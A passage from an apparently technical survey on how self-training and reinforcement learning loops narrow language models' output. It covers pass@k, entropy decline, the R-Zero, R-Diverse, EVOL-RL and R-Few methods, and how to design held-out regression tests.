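where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n without replacement are all wrong. With n = 20, c = 2 and k = 10, it is 90/380, so the estimate is 76%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% into the formula 1 − (1 − q)^k would give only 65%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the estimator has no such bias. The score for a test set is the average over its problems.

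Suppose that, in a set of 100 problems, model A solves each of 80 in half of its attempts and never solves the other 20. Model B always solves 50 of the 100 and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 79.9% | 50% |

A loop that moves from A to B gains ten points on pass@1 but loses 30 problems that the model could solve before. If the loop draws ten answers per problem and has a sound verifier, pass@10 is also the share of problems that will supply training data in the next round. Model A would supply solutions to about 80 problems and model B to 50, so the round after B would train on fewer problems. The section on held-out tests covers a related pattern, self-improvement reversal.

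pass@k has blind spots of its own. A model can lose all but one of its methods for a problem without any change in the score. Guessing also inflates it: random choices on a five-option question reach a pass@10 of 89%. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that their models had solved in GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. The base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Unit tests for programs leave far less room for guessing.

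### Entropy during training

Policy entropy is cheap to record because the model computes token probabilities anyway. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, estimate it from sampled answers as

H = −(1/|D|) Σ_x (1/|y_x|) Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where D is the set of prompts, y_x is the answer to prompt x, |y_x| is its length in tokens, and π is the probability of each token given the text before it. They ran Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero self-play on code models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Entropy declined in both, at different rates.

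In another run of the 3-billion-parameter model, Chae and colleagues froze the proposer, the role that writes problems, and updated only the solver. Entropy stayed higher than in the standard run. They suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on the model and speeds up the decline in entropy. In the standard runs, the proposer's entropy remained above the solver's. Rewarding the proposer for problems that the solver gets right half the time had little effect on entropy and lowered final validation accuracy by 2%.

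Other kinds of reinforcement learning show the same decline. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a single run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that entropy under common algorithms often drops early and continues towards zero, because the token updates that lower it outweigh those that raise it. According to earlier work cited in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), the change depends on the limit on how far one update can shift a token's probability, the number of updates on samples from an older version of the model, and the variety of the training data.

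A formula from Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, helps to explain the decline. A model gives each possible token v a raw score z_v, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities π(v). The expected change in the logit in one update is

E[Δz_v] = η · π(v) · [(1 − π(v)) · A(v) − Σ_(u≠v) π(u) · A(u)]

where η is the learning rate and A(v), the advantage, is how much better than average the reward for v is. Suppose the first token decides the method. Method X is correct and has a probability of 50%, method Y is also correct and has 5%, and the remaining 45% leads to wrong answers. The average reward is 0.55, so both correct methods have an advantage of 0.45. The logit of X rises by 0.225η and that of Y by only 0.0225η, because the model samples X ten times as often. With η = 1, the ratio of X to Y grows from 10 to about 12.2 in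 one step.

Under the filtering formula given earlier, a verifier that treats both methods equally leaves this ratio unchanged on average. This kind of reinforcement learning increases the ratio even with such a verifier. Real networks follow the reinforcement learning formula only roughly, as with the earlier formulas, but the direction of the predicted change is consistent with the observed loss of entropy.

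In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that average token entropy rose in some models while the entropy of their final answers fell, so wording can become less predictable even as answers become more uniform. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating entropy as a direct proxy for the variety of reasoning paths a model can sample.

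Yue and colleagues also tested the link by raising the sampling temperature of trained models until their entropy matched the base model's. On one maths competition set, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained models' pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy accounts for only part of the loss.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

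Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with a verifier teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. This matters for self-training because a loop that only makes existing abilities more reliable will eventually stop improving the model. Most of the evidence comes from single training runs, but these resemble loops with very short rounds, since the model keeps generating answers and learning from their scores.

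Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They used the same prompts and sampling settings for both and drew up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, one 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

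They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

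Between steps 150 and 450, the model gained 3.2 points in pass@1 on the test problems and lost 4.4 in pass@256. On MATH500, a separate maths test, pass@256 first rose from 96.2 to 97.2, then fell to 95.4. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the 821 test problems. Their data is therefore better evidence that models narrow as training continues than that they narrow from the start.

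The main case for the opposite view is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Its developers argued in 2025 that a model can find new solutions if training continues for long enough. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tried to keep entropy up with measures such as a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) also contradicts Yue and colleagues. On LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test that is hard to pass by guessing, its 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting model by about 10% at every k up to 1,024. In both projects, the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions.

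Wu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ProRL, then tested the ProRL models on 3,404 questions, drawing between 1,024 and 16,384 answers to each and recording which questions each model solved at least once. The second ProRL model gained 48 questions, nine in mathematics and 39 in other subjects, and lost 175. On three families of puzzles, the first ProRL model kept its lead at the largest sample size tested. The 7-billion-parameter AceReason model gained 28 questions and lost 56, so its advantage in programming did not extend to the whole set.

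A large improvement at k = 1 can hide these losses. On a puzzle that involves counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of questions in one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL reached 30% and the base model 40%. On a hard graph-colouring task, by contrast, ProRL scored 96% in one attempt and the base model 12%, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Training made the model far more reliable on this task without reducing its coverage.

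According to Chae and colleagues, a solution with a probability of exactly zero also stays at zero in self-play. But Wu and colleagues note that a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero, so it is more useful to ask how many samples it takes to find a solution.

Yao and colleagues proposed that each side is right about a different stage of training. At first, training strengthens solutions that the model already samples often, which narrows its range. Once those solutions are close to their maximum probability, a better but rarer one can become more probable when the model happens to sample it, so longer training should widen the range again.

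Later evidence mostly points the other way. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through about 7,500 maths problems. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but most of these gains came early, while losses continued to build up. From the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. On two tests, Wu and colleagues likewise saw coverage grow midway through training and then end below its starting point. Neither result rules out a recovery in much longer runs, but the ProRL models, which were trained for much longer, also lost more questions than they gained.

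Chen and colleagues trace the losses to training on problems that the model can already solve. A problem solved once in eight attempts has an estimated success rate of 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. More training on it cannot raise that figure but still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Every sampled answer to these problems is wrong, so the updates can only make those answers less likely, which leaves more probability for all others.

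They then developed a method that gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. The method kept pass@256 at the base model's level on one of the harder tests and raised it from 80.9% to 81.1% on another and from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025. The AIME gain is only three problems out of 30, so the evidence that the method prevents losses is stronger than the evidence that it adds abilities.

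The largest reported gain depends on a teacher that supplies solutions the model was not finding for itself. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that a common algorithm learns nothing from the reward when every sampled answer to a problem fails, because no answer scores above or below the average. In each of three rounds, they therefore trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues had similarly found that training on a stronger model's solutions raises the whole pass@k curve.

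Tasks with many steps give reinforcement learning more room to add abilities. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that act, see the result and act again. The trained agents consistently beat the base model as the number of attempts grew. The base model might also have taken most of their individual actions, but it gave the complete sequences a much lower probability. Greater reliability at each step can let a model complete kinds of tasks that it almost always failed before. For example, a model that makes the right choice 70% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake in 0.08% of attempts, while a model that makes the right choice 95% of the time does so in 36%.

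In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement came from recovering after errors and from the later stages of a task. On a multi-turn coding task, a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@8 rose from 48.3% to 59.0% when the agent had all ten turns, but fell from 34.0% to 29.2% when it had a quarter of them.

For single-answer tasks, the evidence so far favours Yue and colleagues' broader claim that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly concentrates abilities the model already has, but not their claim that the trained model solves no new problems. All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

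### When narrowing is harmless

Training is meant to remove some variety. A model that no longer writes wrong answers or malformed code has less varied output and is better for it. Many tasks, such as returning data in a fixed format, have only one acceptable output. Measuring variety only among correct answers separates this narrowing from the loss of useful methods.

How people will use the model also matters. In the example above, someone who takes the first answer does better with model B, which is right 50% of the time compared with 40% for model A, but someone who can run ten programs through unit tests and keep one that passes does better with model A. Losses at high k matter for a model that will generate the next round's training data, even if no user would notice them. Variety among the wrong answers also helps in a loop that relies on majority voting, as it did in Zuo and colleagues'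 experiment.

*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, treats entropy as collapsed only if it keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising. This rule avoids false alarms when the model is simply becoming more confident in good behaviour. However, it would miss the decline in Yue and colleagues' experiment, because pass@1 kept rising as pass@256 fell, so a loop also needs a direct test of coverage.

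### Setting a baseline

Developers need a baseline to interpret a diversity score, so before the first round they should sample the starting model on a fixed set of held-out prompts and save the outputs. In every later round, they should repeat the measurement with the same prompts, temperature, number of samples, length limit and verifier, and for agents the same number of turns. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same. For example, going from eight samples to 32 would more than double the chance of seeing the listing method in the divisor problem. Developers can also use the same prompts to measure the anchor entropy for monitoring slow drift.

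A fixed temperature can suit one version of the model better than another. Yue and colleagues chose 0.6 because their base model became less coherent above 1.0, while the trained model remained stable. Occasionally comparing versions at several temperatures shows whether a loss of diversity is real or whether the new version only needs a higher temperature.

Developers should also measure the starting model twice, since some problems will change from solved to unsolved by chance. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts. A problem with no success in 256 attempts could have a true success rate of about 1.2%. If two runs of the same model differ by ten problems, a difference of ten between rounds is not evidence that the model has changed.

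## Keeping the training data diverse

Developers can protect variety at four points in each round of the loop: when the model samples, when a filter selects, when training assigns rewards, and when they mix the new data with older or human data. Sampling and selection can only draw on what the model still produces. Rewards can push the model towards unusual output, and mixing can bring back variety it has lost.

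### Sampling

A temperature below 1 makes common output more common every round, which is a reason to sample at 1 or above. However, raising the temperature above 1 also causes more errors. Suppose a model chooses between two methods with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and at each of 300 tokens it has a 0.1% chance of making an error that ruins the solution. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 changes the split between the methods to 86% and 14%. It also roughly triples the chance of an error at each token, so the share of solutions without one falls from 74% to 39%. A verifier can remove the failures, but the loop then needs about twice as many samples for the same amount of data.

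A sampler that cuts off unlikely tokens loses rare output, even at a temperature of 1. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a top-p of 0.99, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 99% of the probability. The sampler therefore cannot produce a method that starts with a token from the remaining 1%.

Developers can vary the prompts to make the output more diverse without making each token less reliable. Each prompt can name a different topic or method, or show different examples. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write maths problems but gave it the same request every time, so all differences between the problems came from random sampling.

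### Removing duplicates and limiting clusters

Self-Instruct, a 2022 method in which a model writes new instructions based on a small human-written set, has a simple rule against near-duplicates. It adds an instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every instruction already there is below 0.7. For two texts of m and n words,

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

where L is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

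Two pairs of generated problems from the R-Diverse paper show what this rule catches and misses. Both problems in the first pair ask for the number of ways to arrange the letters of MATHEMATICS with no two vowels adjacent, but one begins "Find the number of ways" and the other "How many ways can you". They have 20 and 19 words and share a sequence of 15, so their overlap is (2 × 15)/(20 + 19), or 0.77, and the rule rejects the second. The problems in the other pair ask for the number of ways to paint a row of houses so that no two neighbours match. One has ten houses and three colours, and the other has twenty houses, ten colours and a mayor who assigns them. The same formula solves both, k(k − 1)^(n−1) for n houses and k colours, but their overlap is only 0.44, so the rule keeps both.

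Limits on the number of items per problem or per cluster also apply at this stage. Singh and colleagues' limit of ten solutions per problem stopped easy problems from dominating the data, but it did not protect rare methods. A limit per method does protect them. In the divisor problem, the verifier kept six solutions that work from the exponents and two that list the divisors. A limit of two per method leaves equal numbers of each but discards half the solutions.

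Such a limit can also make mistakes more common in the training data. One of the six exponent solutions contains two errors that cancel. If the sorting step treats that solution as a third method, a limit of one solution per method raises its share from one in eight to one in three.

### Rewarding unusual solutions

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, added a novelty reward to Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote training. In their method, EVOL-RL, the vote still decides which answers training favours, and novelty only ranks answers on the same side of the vote. An embedding model compares the reasoning in each answer with the reasoning in the others, and the novelty of answer i is

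u_i = 1 − (a_i + m_i) / 2

where a_i is its average similarity to the answers on its own side and m_i is its highest similarity to any answer. EVOL-RL rescales these values to run from 0 to 1 within each side. With v_i as the rescaled value, the rewards are

- majority answers: 0.5 + 0.5 · v_i
- other valid answers: −1 + 0.5 · v_i
- answers without a valid final number: −1

Every majority answer therefore gets a higher reward than every minority answer. In the divisor problem, the thirteen solutions ending in 23 get between 0.5 and 1, while the eight correct ones get between −1 and −0.5. Training still makes the correct answers less likely, but it penalises the more unusual of them less. A weakness of the rescaling is that the most unusual answer in a group gets the full bonus even if all the answers are nearly identical.

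EVOL-RL also adds a small reward for policy entropy, and it lets a single update raise a token's probability further than it can lower it, which helps rare but well-rewarded answers. Zhou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the AIME 2024 problems without their answers and tested it on AIME 2025.

| Version | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.5 | 30.0 |
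| Majority vote alone | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1 | 42.0 |
| Without the novelty reward | 15.9 | 37.4 |
| Without the looser upper limit | 8.1 | 31.1 |
| Without the entropy reward | 6.6 | 27.8 |
| Without the limit and entropy parts | 9.2 | 32.2 |

Training with the vote alone lowered the model's pass@16 by more than a third, while EVOL-RL raised it above its starting level. Novelty contributed least here, and removing both supporting parts did less harm than removing either one, so their effects are not additive. Novelty mattered more when the researchers trained on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 test. Removing it there lowered pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2 to 27.0.

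The method also appears to keep correct answers among the samples when the majority vote is wrong. For questions with a wrong majority, Zhou and colleagues measured how often at least one sampled answer was right. Over a full run, this share fell from 46.6% to 34.4% under plain majority voting and stayed at about 50% under EVOL-RL. They note that having a correct answer among the samples does not guarantee that the model will ever overturn the wrong majority.

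The average answer also more than tripled in length under EVOL-RL between steps 40 and 105 of one run, while it became slightly shorter under majority voting. Longer reasoning may explain part of the gain, and it makes each round take more compute. The three parts also helped a loop with a correctness verifier, raising pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 points on AIME 2025.

### Rewarding new problems: R-Zero

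In self-play, the problems can become repetitive as well as the solutions. R-Zero starts with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes problems and a solver that answers them. The solver samples several answers to each problem, and s is the share that agree with the most common one. In R-Diverse's account, the challenger's reward is

R = min(s, 1 − s) − |C| / |B|

where |B| is the number of problems in the batch and |C| is the number in the same cluster as this one. If nine of ten answers agree, the first term is 0.1. It peaks at 0.5 when five agree and falls to 0.2 when only two do. The aim is to find problems at the edge of the solver's ability, but s measures agreement and not correctness, so an ambiguous problem that splits the answers can also earn a high reward.

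The second term penalises repetition. R-Zero computes BLEU, the word-overlap score described earlier, for each pair of problems in the batch and groups the problems that overlap most. In a batch of 128, a problem in a cluster of 32 loses 0.25, half the maximum reward, while a problem alone in its cluster loses less than 0.01. After R-Zero updates the challenger, the challenger writes new problems. R-Zero keeps those with s between 0.3 and 0.8 and trains the solver on them, using majority-vote pseudo-labels.

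Huang and colleagues reported that R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on maths tests by 6.49 points. According to *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), that improvement covers three rounds with a total of 45 solver updates. In longer runs, the method seems to peak at about this point. In Li, He and colleagues' experiments, the same model started at 42.6, reached 49.1 after round 3 and fell back to 42.9 by round 5. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds and also saw a peak of 49.1 in round 3. By round ten, the model was 11.6 points below its starting score. R-Zero's first author co-wrote this second paper, so a poor reimplementation is unlikely to explain the decline.

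The size of the decline varies. In Li, He and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 54.7 to 53.1, still well above its starting score of 49.2. Some other loops level off. *Dr. Zero*, which relies on a search environment, gained little after its second round. *RemoteZero* (2026) improved for six rounds on a fixed pool of geospatial questions, with smaller gains towards the end. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), whose loop writes its own questions about images, peaked by round 6 and then declined. Loops that write their own problems may be more prone to decline, but these cases are too few to establish that.

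In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and found that accuracy peaked in round 4 and then declined. Common diversity measures, including policy entropy, distinct-n, self-BLEU and the variance of the rewards, fluctuated but gave little warning of the decline.

### Repetition that R-Zero misses

Li, He and colleagues identify two gaps in R-Zero's penalty. It compares problems only within the current batch, so the challenger can repeat problems from earlier rounds without being penalized. It also compares wording, so two problems that need the same skill can count as different.

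To check for repetition across rounds, GPT-4o compared each new problem with the three most similar earlier ones. Under R-Zero, the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%, even as the penalty for repetition fell. GPT-4o was told to count problems that use the same technique as duplicates and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt, so the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

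Li, Huang and colleagues give stronger evidence for the second gap. They had GPT-5.6 Sol sort 200 of R-Zero's fifth-round problems by mathematical structure. The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample, so the largest must contain at least 40 problems. BLEU split that type into 22 clusters. Each of 40 problems would incur a penalty of 0.20 if they formed a single cluster, but less than 0.01 if they were divided evenly into 22. The penalty therefore did little to steer the challenger away from writing more of them.

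R-Diverse closes the first gap with a memory of problems from all earlier rounds, limited to those that passed the agreement filter. The challenger's reward loses an additional penalty:

P = 0.5 · max(0, M − 0.5) + 0.5 · max(0, A − 0.25)

M is the new problem's highest similarity to any problem in the memory, and A is its average similarity to all of them. The first part of the penalty discourages copies of a single old problem, and the second discourages problems from areas the loop has already covered heavily. With M = 0.9 and A = 0.35, the penalty is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which is half of the largest possible reward for difficulty.

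To close the second gap, R-Diverse compares solution procedures instead of wording. A coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, turns each problem into a short Python function, with the numbers as inputs and neutral letters in place of names such as "apples" or "speed". In one of the paper's examples, a farm has chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs in total. The function solves x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94, and returns y, the number of rabbits. A problem about motorcycles and cars with a known number of vehicles and wheels produces the same equations. A second model then converts the code into embeddings, and R-Diverse uses their similarity for both the new penalty and the one within the batch.

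The code does not have to be correct, because R-Diverse uses it only for comparison. The approach works only for problems that can be written as programs, and Li, He and colleagues acknowledge that it may not extend to subjects that are hard to formalise.

The memory penalty keeps moving the challenger to new kinds of problems, so the solver could forget how to solve the old ones. R-Diverse therefore draws 30% of each round's solver training set from the memory. This replay helps preserve the solver's skills, but it also repeats any wrong labels from earlier rounds, because the memory stores each problem with its original pseudo-label.

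### What R-Diverse's five rounds show

On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse's average score across seven maths tests rose every round and reached 52.6 in round 5, when R-Zero's had fallen to 42.9. Much of this steadiness comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems and on which the score moved between 2 and 16 from round to round.

| Round | Average of seven tests | Average without AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
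| Start | 42.6 | 48.7 |
| 1 | 49.0 | 55.2 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 58.1 |
| 3 | 50.7 | 58.1 |
| 4 | 51.6 | 57.6 |
| 5 | 52.6 | 59.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. The model then stayed about level before improving again in round 5. It had no drop comparable to R-Zero's six-point fall, and the 8-billion-parameter model also avoided a decline, rising from 49.2 to 56.5.

The researchers then removed one part of R-Diverse at a time from the smaller model's training.

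| Part removed | Maths average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.59 | |
| Memory penalty and replay | 49.62 | −2.97 |
| Both parts of the memory penalty | 49.88 | −2.71 |
| Highest-similarity part only | 50.60 | −1.99 |
| Average-similarity part only | 50.64 | −1.95 |
| Replay only | 51.18 | −1.41 |
| Comparison by skill | 50.50 | −2.09 |
| Conversion to code only | 50.79 | −1.80 |
| Embedding similarity only | 51.05 | −1.54 |

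Memory across rounds appears to matter most, followed by comparison by skill. The two parts of the memory penalty overlap, because removing both lowers performance by less than the sum of the drops from removing each. The paper gives no results from repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be chance. The AIME 2025 score swung by ten points between rounds 3 and 4, which moves the average by 1.4 points, as much as the whole reported effect of replay.

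Li, Huang and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for R-Diverse over R-Zero. They gave every method five rounds and reported its best one. R-Diverse scored 49.8 and R-Zero 49.1, a gap of 0.7 points compared with 3.5 in the original paper. They were testing a competing method of their own. Their result casts doubt on how much R-Diverse raises the best score, but it doesn't show whether R-Diverse prevents later decline, the problem it addresses, because reporting the best round hides any decline that follows.

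R-Diverse outlasted R-Zero over five rounds under the same conditions, but those rounds amount to only 75 solver updates, too few to show whether R-Diverse prevents the decline or delays it. Both models tested also come from the same family. Outside mathematics, the smaller model had largely stopped improving by round 3. Over the next two rounds it gained 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and lost 0.3 and 0.4 points on two other general tests. The paper doesn't report pass@k, so its evidence covers the variety of problems but not whether the solver kept several ways of solving them.

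### Human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) steers the challenger with human data instead of a stronger penalty. Its method, R-Few, randomly samples roughly 2,300 or 11,600 questions (1% or 5%) from WebInstruct, a collection of questions from the web. Before the challenger writes a problem, R-Few puts zero to five of the sampled questions in the prompt as examples. With none, the challenger works much as in R-Zero, so the loop can still explore beyond the human data.

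The solver also trains on the human questions. R-Few ranks human and generated questions together by how often the solver succeeds, keeps those in the middle, and gives extra weight to the human ones.

| Version | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all 232,000 questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

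The scores are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The first 2,300 questions added 1.7 and 1.4 points to R-Zero's results, and using five times as many questions added another 0.8 and 1.6 points. The larger model scored higher than General-Reasoner, which was trained on the whole collection, but the smaller one scored 3.6 points lower.

Yu and colleagues did not test R-Few with only the human questions removed. They did find that removing any one of three other parts (the challenger's training, its warm-up on the required format, or the selection by difficulty) lowered the maths average by two to three points, so some of the gain over R-Zero may come from these parts. The human questions do influence what the model learns, however. When they came from one subject, the model tended to improve most in that subject.

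R-Few and R-Diverse are hard to rank because their R-Zero baselines differ by 4.2 points on the five maths tests that both papers used, which is more than either method gained. On the smaller model, R-Few with 5% human data beat its baseline by 2.7 points, and R-Diverse beat its own by 2.3. In practice, R-Few needs a source of suitable human questions, while R-Diverse needs problems that can be converted to code.

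### Archives of solutions

Unlike replay, which draws on old data in general, an archive keeps examples of each kind of solution. MAP-Elites, an algorithm from evolutionary computing, divides possible solutions into cells by their features and keeps the best one found in each cell. A self-training loop could similarly store verified solutions to each problem by method and draw equally from the methods every round. If a round produced no solution to the divisor problem that lists the divisors, the archive would supply one from an earlier round, so the method could not drop out of the data by chance.

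R-Diverse's memory is a partial version of this idea, but it stores problems instead of methods, and its penalty pushes the challenger away from them. R-Diverse, R-Zero, R-Few and EVOL-RL all lack a solution archive, so their results don't show how well one works. An archive would have the same weakness as a limit per method, because a wrong solution that looks unusual would get its own cell. The solution would stay there until someone removed it, so developers should re-check stored solutions whenever the verifier improves.

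### The costs of rewarding diversity

Novelty rewards can favour problems that are unusual because they are flawed. Li, He and colleagues present one fifth-round problem as an example of growing sophistication. In it, n is "super-divisible" if dividing φ(n), a standard function in number theory, by every divisor of n leaves a prime remainder, and the solver must find the smallest such n with one further property. But 1 divides every n and always leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime, so no such number exists. R-Diverse's conversion to code does not help here, because the coding model is instructed to infer the most likely meaning of a flawed problem. The problem therefore gets clean code and can count as new.

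The difficulty reward makes this worse, since solvers often disagree about questions that make no sense. When Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check R-Zero's problems, the share of valid ones fell from 76.5% in round 1 to 39.5% in round 5. The agreement filter made the training data worse, lowering the valid share to 27.6%. They then trained the solver separately on 1,273 problems, 507 of them invalid, and on the same set with those 507 repaired. The solver averaged 49.9 in maths with the repaired set and 46.5 with the original, barely above the untrained model's 46.2. Repetition is therefore not the only cause of R-Zero's decline, and may not be the main one.

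Their own method, R-Quest, checks validity before novelty. It first trains the solver to recognise invalid problems, using labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, and penalises the challenger when more than half of nine responses reject a problem. A frozen copy of the original model then compares each remaining problem with eight others from the batch, and the challenger gets no reward for a problem if any of the eight is of the same type. A problem has a 43% chance of passing (0.9^8) if 10% of the other problems are of its type, and a 6% chance if 30% are. R-Quest was still improving in round ten, when it scored 51.9 and R-Zero scored 34.6. Better diversity explains only part of this gap, because the labels from a much stronger model gave R-Quest outside information that R-Zero did not have.

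A strong diversity reward can also pay for wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues analyse a simplified objective that adds λ times the average difference between two sampled answers to the model's accuracy. Suppose there is one correct answer and one wrong one, with a difference of 1 between them. If the model gives the wrong answer with probability w, the objective is

1 − w + 2λw(1 − w)

The best choice is w = 0 for λ up to 0.5, but at λ = 1 it is w = 1/4, which means the reward is highest when the model is wrong a quarter of the time. EVOL-RL avoids this trade-off within its own rewards by giving every majority answer a higher reward than any minority answer, though this protects accuracy only when the majority is right. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored one point lower than plain majority voting on MATH-500 in one setting and 0.6 points lower on a general reasoning test, but it had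 the higher pass@1 in most comparisons.

The model can also raise its score on a diversity measure without making its output more varied. In Yu and colleagues' run of R-Zero, the variety of two-word sequences in the problems fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps and then rose again. The rise coincided with a sharp increase in the problems' length, and longer problems contain more different word pairs. Measures of meaning are harder to inflate, but a challenger could still do it by adding an arbitrary condition that changes a problem's code and requires no new skill from the solver.

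Developers should therefore judge diversity with a measure that the reward does not use. R-Diverse's evaluation only partly does this, since most of its measures rely on the same code embeddings as its penalty. A more independent measure used GPT-4o to identify duplicates, although the embeddings still determined which earlier problems it was shown. By this strict standard, the share of R-Diverse's new problems that were duplicates fell from 59% to 53% over the course of training, so more than half still repeated old ones.

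## Held-out and out-of-distribution regression tests

Varied training data does not guarantee a better model. To check whether a round of training helped, developers test the new version on problems from outside the training loop and compare its results with those of earlier versions. The tests have to cover the abilities that training might damage and include enough items for developers to tell a real decline from chance.

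### A test suite in four parts

A loop that trains on questions like the divisor problem could use the following suite.

| Part | Example | What a decline suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh items from the target task | How many positive divisors does 200 have? | The model has memorised its training problems or learned the evaluator's mistakes |
| Harder items of the same kind | What is the smallest number with exactly 30 divisors? | Training has favoured easy problems, or the model has lost rare methods |
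| Out-of-distribution tasks | A geometry proof or a logic puzzle | The model has learned habits that suit only its training problems |
| A fixed battery of unrelated abilities and safety behaviour | Translating a letter, or refusing to help with a fraud | Training has damaged abilities that the loop does not exercise |

If scores on all four parts fall at once, developers should check the test software first. The software may accept only a bare number as the final answer, in which case a model that starts ending its solutions with a sentence can fail every item without losing any ability.

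Each part of a regression test needs its own score, because an average can hide a serious loss. Suppose one combines 500 target items with 100 safety items. If accuracy rises by 6 points on the target items and falls by 20 on the safety items, the overall score still rises by 1.7 points.

The regression tests can be existing benchmarks. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used six, covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) included two safety tests because earlier work had found that further training often erodes a model's safety behaviour.

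### Self-improvement reversal

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) gave early evidence that a model can improve at the task it trains on while declining elsewhere, a pattern they call self-improvement reversal. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: commonsense questions (CSQA), grade-school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH) and short Python programs (MBPP). In the first round, each model trained on the solutions supplied with the dataset. In each later round, the latest model wrote 50 answers per problem, and a correctness check sorted them into right and wrong.

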